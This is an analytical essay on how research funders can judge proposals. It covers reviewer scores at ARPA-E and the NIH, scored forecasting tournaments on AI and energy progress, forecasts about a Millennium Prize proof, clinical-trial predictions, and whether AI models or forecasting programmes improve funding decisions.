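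Among proposals with the same average score, directors favoured those on which reviewers disagreed. A proposal with marks of 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with three 3s. Directors seem to have been drawn to proposals with a champion, meaning at least one reviewer who rated the proposal highly. A hostile reviewer made little difference. Among proposals with at least three reviews, the effect of disagreement itself was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of having a champion was stronger. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score. Their preference for disagreement may not be unusual. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists generally prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree, and that acting on this preference would change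 about a tenth of marginal decisions in a process like the NIH's.

The next table compares projects with low average scores to the rest, adjusted for programme, type of organisation and size of award. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Result by early 2016 | All projects | Difference for low-scored projects, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 (−20 to +9) |
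| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 (−20 to +25) |
| Private funding, a product or other market activity | 32% | +3 (−14 to +20) |
| Any of these | 75% | +4 (−10 to +18) |
| All three | 8% | −2 (−16 to +13) |

Data from 165 projects suggest that low-scored projects did about as well as the others, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a large difference in either direction. Two of the 15 comparisons were exceptions, including one in which projects with one very low score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

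The directors may have known better than the reviewers, but the same result would appear if the scores were worthless and the directors chose at random, because any set of projects would then do as well as any other. Telling these explanations apart would require results for the well-scored proposals that the directors passed over, which Goldstein and Kearney did not have. A funder could find out by funding a few randomly chosen low-scored proposals alongside the directors' picks. The study does show that discretion changed what ARPA-E funded, and that the change did no obvious harm within a few years, which is too soon to count breakthroughs.

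The NIH data contain a little evidence in favour of discretion. About 1% of the grants Li and Agha studied had scores worse than the 50th percentile, so staff must have made an exception to fund them. These grants got more citations than their scores predicted. Staff rarely used this discretion, though, and may have overruled the panel only when the case was obvious, whereas ARPA-E's directors overruled the scores about half the time.

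### From one field to several

Nearly all these studies judge success by citations, publications and patents. These measures are convenient because every project can have them, but they weren't chosen through any agreement among supporters of different agendas about what matters. Biologists might cite the paper on the invented worm instrument every time they used it. The theorem could make AI much safer and get only a few dozen citations from other mathematicians, and a company might keep the best AI tests secret so that nobody could train a system to pass them.

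Reviewers may not be trying to predict citations. Clancy describes a study of 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review* that found no clear relationship between review scores and later citations. The reviewers wrote mostly about whether the argument was sound, and only 6% of their criticisms concerned the choice of topic. If reviewers are looking for careful work, a low correlation with citations, which measure popularity, doesn't prove that they failed.

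The studies also make comparisons only within fields. Li and Agha compared grants only with others from the same panel and year, because 100 citations may be average in one field and exceptional in another. Goldstein and Kearney left out ARPA-E's "open" programmes, which take proposals on any energy technology, partly because the agency doesn't compare those proposals directly with one another. Those programmes would have been the closest thing in the data to a choice between agendas.

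NIH scores couldn't have helped with such a choice anyway, because a percentile ranks a proposal only within its own panel. The best proposal in a dull field gets the same score as the best in an exciting one. Each NIH institute then funds proposals down its list until its budget runs out. Neuroscientists could correctly rank the worm instrument first among neuroscience proposals, and mathematicians could correctly rank the theorem first among mathematics proposals, without helping the funder with $10 million choose between them.

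## How well experts have forecast scientific progress

Unlike a review score, a probability means the same thing in every field. If neuroscientists give the worm instrument a 50% chance of success and mathematicians give the theorem 4%, the funder can compare the two numbers directly, as long as both groups forecast well. To find out whether they do, someone has to collect forecasts with deadlines and check them against the results once the deadlines pass.

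### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if about 30% of the things they call 30% likely come true. They can achieve this by giving every project the average success rate, but that doesn't help anyone choose between projects. The Brier score also takes into account how well forecasters distinguish projects that succeed from those that fail. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

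Suppose that three out of ten projects succeed.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 30% for all ten | 0.21 |
| Jack | 60% for five, of which three succeed, and 0% for the other five | 0.12 |
| Kim | 90% for all ten | 0.57 |

Ivy and Jack are both perfectly calibrated, but only Jack could have told the funder which five projects to drop. The score also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance is p but reports r has an expected score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when r equals p.

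Hardly anyone scores long-range forecasts about research. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) attribute this to slow feedback and a lack of good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Many forecasts also depend on a condition that may never be met, such as the forecasts in the 2023 pilot that assumed someone would fund the projects.

Forecasts are harder to check when the probabilities are small. Suppose one adviser gives each theorem of a certain kind a 4% chance of being proved within five years, and another gives each a 0.5% chance. Mathematicians try 20 of them in that time and prove none. That result had a 44% chance if the first adviser was right and a 90% chance if the second was, so it favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

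### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. They included specialists and "superforecasters", a name Tetlock and his colleagues first gave to the most accurate 2% of people in an earlier tournament on world politics.

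By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a comparison sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The two groups had similar totals but made different mistakes. The table shows the six results for which the institute gives both groups' forecasts. The first three rows are about tests of AI models. Each percentage is the probability that a group gave to what actually happened.

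| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kg in 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
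| Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of CO₂ from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. In every row, the specialists predicted more progress than the superforecasters did, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon removal. A funder who asks specialists should probably expect a more optimistic forecast than generalists would give, without assuming that it is too high.

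The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they look, because they all depended on the same improvement in language models. A forecaster who didn't anticipate that improvement would be wrong about all four.

Individual forecasters did no better than two trivial rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The institute points out that many questions favored these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results support starting from a trend where one exists, as with the worm's neurons, and asking experts why it might change.

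The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on distant risks to trust. They found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. So far, then, a funder can't use forecasters' short-term accuracy to decide which side to believe about the long term. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed people on what they thought AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, and the table below shows the results. Some starting scores rose when OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, and the table uses the higher scores.

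| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
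| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than the tournament's. The median forecast was more accurate than assuming no change on all five AI tests and on revenue, and less accurate only on public concern. It was too high on one of the tests, so these forecasters didn't underestimate everything.

The comparison favors AI Digest's respondents, though, because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three and could see a steep trend that had hardly begun in 2022. They were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through social media and AI Digest's newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Within the survey, however, those who expected this did no better than those who expected it to take longer.

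The forecasters did worse on questions further from test scores. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the hacking risk from its models, 65% for the risk from models acting on their own, and 30% for the risk of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three linked questions are weak evidence, but Epoch AI reasonably concludes from the whole survey that people forecast real-world effects badly partly because they have less data on them to extrapolate.

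### The Millennium question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is a group of 339 experts who forecast AI's progress every month. In August and September 2025, the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered, giving median probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters gave nearly the same figure for 2030, at 20.5% compared with the experts' 20.4%.

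OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. The survey question is still unresolved, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* bar it from considering a solution until a recognised outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute took seven years to recognise the Poincaré proof, the only earlier winner. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) confirmed in December that nobody had yet received a prize for the new work. If the institute took seven years again, the answer for 2030 would be "no", and a forecast of 20%, which looks badly wrong now, would score well.

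That 20% therefore partly reflected expectations about mathematics and may also have reflected expectations about how a committee would act. The institute can recognise a proof by the end of 2030 only if somebody publishes it by the end of 2028, so an expert who gave 20% for 2030 must have given at least a 20% chance to publication by 2028. The institute would almost certainly recognise a correct proof published by then before 2040, so an expert who gave 60% for 2040 can't have put the chance of such a proof much above 60%. The median answers are therefore compatible with a chance of a correct proof by 2028 anywhere from 20% to about 60%.

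For a proof to be recognized by 2027, it had to be published before the end of 2025, a few months after the survey, which was close to impossible. Yet at least half the experts gave recognition by 2027 a 10% chance or more. Some may have thought a proof was imminent, but it seems more likely that most of them hadn't allowed for the two-year rule. If they ignored it for 2027, they probably ignored it for 2030 as well, and their 20% for 2030 mostly reflected their view of the research.

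The experts probably underestimated how soon AI would produce a proof. It is harder to say by how much, because this is a single case and events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Few of the respondents are likely to have been specialists in the problems, since the panel was made up of computer scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers.

#### One superforecaster's reasoning

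Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He read the fine print first and gave 2027 almost no chance because of the two-year rule. He rejected a base rate of one solution every 25 years because most of the problems are much older than the prize. He wasn't sure how much weight to give AI's scores on mathematics tests, since the prize problems require far longer thought.

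A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which the press later suggested was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype or a serious report from someone who could see the work. He concluded that it should count for a lot, and guessed that the other panelists had either missed it or given more weight to the prize rules.

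To move from 20% (odds of one to four) to 40% (two to three) because of Hassabis's statement alone, someone would have to think he was about 2.7 times as likely to say such a thing if a solution was coming as he would be if it wasn't. Mayland didn't do this calculation, and other considerations also raised his estimate, but it shows that his jump needed only moderate trust in a lab leader.

Hassabis turned out to be roughly right about the date and apparently about the problem, though a rival company got there first. One sceptic on the panel had cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the problems. Hassabis's success is not a good reason for funders to believe company leaders over mathematicians, because leaders make many such claims and people remember the ones that come true. But Hassabis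 knew about unpublished work, and outsiders who dismissed him as self-interested ignored that information.

Mayland could still get a worse score than the panel. If the institute recognises a solution by the end of 2030, he gets a Brier score of 0.36 for his forecast of 40%, and the panel gets 0.64 for its 20% (lower is better). If recognition takes longer, he gets 0.16 and the panel gets 0.04, even though he was closer to the truth about the research.

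Other forecasting questions on the subject have similar problems. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Before the 2026 proofs, the median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A funder who wants to know when a result will exist should ask only that, and use a separate question to ask when an institution will certify it.

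Some of the expert panel's questions also caused confusion because they ask what share of panelists will agree with a statement in the future. An answer of 30% to such a question doesn't mean that the statement has a 30% chance of being true. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed one of these questions.

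#### What the panel has said since

The panel's later surveys give cleaner evidence that its members were too cautious about AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and one reader noted that earlier models had between them already solved three.

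In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The length was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The highlights published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* don't include an update on the Millennium question, but they show that opinions were changing slowly. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the experts' average had risen by 0.2 in nine months and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

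### Energy costs and clinical trials

Energy technology has a longer record of forecasts that people can check. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares past cost forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from structured interviews with specialists, and others came from simple models. One kind of model assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, and another assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

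The models' central estimates were closer to the real costs than the specialists' were. The models' ranges also contained the real costs much more often, so the specialists had been too sure of themselves. Nearly all the forecasts, from both specialists and models, underestimated progress.

Forecasters greatly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall in the 2010s. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of the annual fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large models of the energy system, whose builders choose many of the assumptions. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. At the average projected rate, costs after ten years would have been 77% of their starting level, but they were about 20%.

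Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated hydrogen and carbon removal, so we can't assume that experts generally underestimate clean technology. One plausible reason for the difference is that factories had been making millions of solar panels for years and costs had clearly been falling, while very few plants removed carbon dioxide from the air. Forecasters of carbon removal had little to go on except announced plans. Demand matters too, since a technology can work well and still find no buyers.

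Medical researchers forecasting their own trials err in a more predictable direction. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin and colleagues asked the leaders of newly registered trials for three probabilities, and 740 replied. Their average Brier scores were:

- 0.25 for whether the trial would meet its main goal, no better than saying 50% every time
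- 0.38 for whether it would recruit enough patients
- 0.52 for whether it would finish on time

All three kinds of forecast were too optimistic. A score of 0.52 is very poor, the same as that of someone who declared total certainty every time and was wrong in 52% of cases. Only about a sixth of the people asked replied, and those who didn't may have been better or worse forecasters.

But the investigators did know something about whether their treatments would work. When one trial met its main goal and another didn't, the leader of the successful trial had stated the higher probability of success about 76% of the time. A funder could therefore lower the forecasts instead of ignoring them. Suppose investigators give a 90% chance to trials that succeed 60% of the time and a 70% chance to trials that succeed 30% of the time, with equal numbers of each. Their Brier score is 0.35. Replacing 90%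 with 60% and 70% with 30% improves it to about 0.23, although the funder has learned nothing new about any trial. To make this correction, a funder would need a record of past forecasts, of the kind the Good Science Project wants agencies to keep.

Doctors with no stake in a trial don't necessarily predict its result better than doctors who have one. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to forecast five trials each within their own subspecialty. They did no better than someone who answered 50% every time. Five trials each is a small sample, since one surprising result can make a good forecaster score badly. The task is also unusually hard, because doctors aren't supposed to assign patients to treatments at random unless there is real doubt about which is better.

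### Can AI models do better?

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI models can predict research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 which had worked better. After they trained it on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers, it chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

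For comparison with the trained model, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs in groups of five. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the model was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact gives 27. The model's lead is therefore suggestive but small in absolute terms. The more solid finding is that the specialists, who spent about nine minutes on each pair, showed no sign of doing better than chance.

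Wen and colleagues also say that untrained models did no better than guessing, but they showed each model every pair twice, in both orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the model changed its answer. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under that rule. The untrained models scored about 50%, so they may have had some skill.

The trained model got 63.6% right on a small set of unpublished ideas, which it can't have read about. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small, specially trained models could match or beat leading general ones, and adds that more experiments are needed to show how much this would help anyone draw up a shortlist. All these tests compare two methods on the same benchmarks. The funder's three agendas share no such test, so there would be nothing to train the model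 on.

Results are poorer for the broader question of whether an advance will happen at all. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions for six AI models. When asked whether an advance would occur by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were much better at picking the method behind an advance from four options. GPT-5.4, the newest model, chose correctly 79% of the time.

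The poor results on the yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence against AI forecasting than they appear. The questions contrast real findings with altered versions that differ in details as small as how a drug acts on one receptor. GPT-5.4 did about as badly on events from before its training data ended, which it might have read about, as on later ones. So the questions seem to measure the ability to tell very similar descriptions apart as much as the ability to forecast.

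Wu and colleagues also found that the models predicted advances too late, by more than nine months on average for GPT-5.4. But the questions covered only advances that had happened by March 2026. If ten inventions each have an even chance of arriving in 2025 or 2035, a sensible forecaster will give an average date of 2030 for each. Someone checking in 2026 will see only the five or so that arrived in 2025, and the forecast will look five years too late for each of them. Davidson's list of successful technologies had the same weakness.

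AI models have been catching up quickly with superforecasters on general questions, such as those about politics and economics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026 the institute thought the two were probably level, but it warned in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and was relying on a statistical extrapolation. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a live contest that August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but the contest's leaderboard is public, which makes the result hard to misrepresent.

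*AI forecasting in 2026* is more cautious. It reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on another leaderboard. It also warns that studies testing models on questions with known answers can be unreliable, because the answers can leak into the models' sources. Models appeal to funders mostly because they are cheap. A model could give probabilities for hundreds of milestones in an afternoon, and the funder could compare their accuracy with that of the human reviewers' forecasts as results came in.

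### Has forecasting changed enough decisions?

Collecting forecasts costs money that could have paid for research. In 2026 a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and had little to show for it, while other causes could point to hens out of cages or lives saved from malaria. On this view, forecasting is a tool without a clear problem to solve, and it survives because it is fun and people in the movement enjoy being right. The objection is compatible with some forecasts being accurate, since it concerns whether they changed what anyone did.

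The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on “Forecasting is way overrated”*, declaring his interest. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and data projects, whose benefits are also hard to trace. He conceded that the impact had fallen far short of what he had hoped for, and that typical experts' accuracy on AI progress had disappointed him.

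One of his examples is public and comes from the 2022 tournament. Participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, but didn't think those scores would settle their disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving then invited proposals for better tests, and the institute says it was told that the tournament contributed to that decision. The forecasts were too low, but they got the direction right, which was enough for this decision.

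Other practitioners agree with the critic's central point. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* argues that even the organisations that champion forecasting seldom use it for their own grants. In a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an organiser of the AI Digest survey said he was unsure how much good the survey had done, but he ran it again because it had taken him only 18 hours to set up.

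The critic seems right that there is little public evidence of benefit for the money spent. Secret successes may be real, but donors have to discount successes they can't inspect. However, the benefit needed to justify the spending isn't enormous. If forecasts move grants to projects that do 20% more good, $100 million of forecasting pays for itself once it has moved $500 million. Neither side has shown whether it has moved that much.

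The argument also groups together very different expenses. A new platform for betting on everything may cost millions, while a funder that already pays reviewers can ask them for a probability and a date at almost no extra cost.

An economist who works on a platform for forecasting social science results said in the discussion that she knew of no randomised trials testing whether forecasts change decisions, and that she was working on one. A funder could run a small trial itself. Its staff would write down how they planned to divide the money, then see the forecasts for a randomly chosen half of the proposals. If they changed their plans no more often for that half than for the other, the forecasts weren't affecting their decisions.
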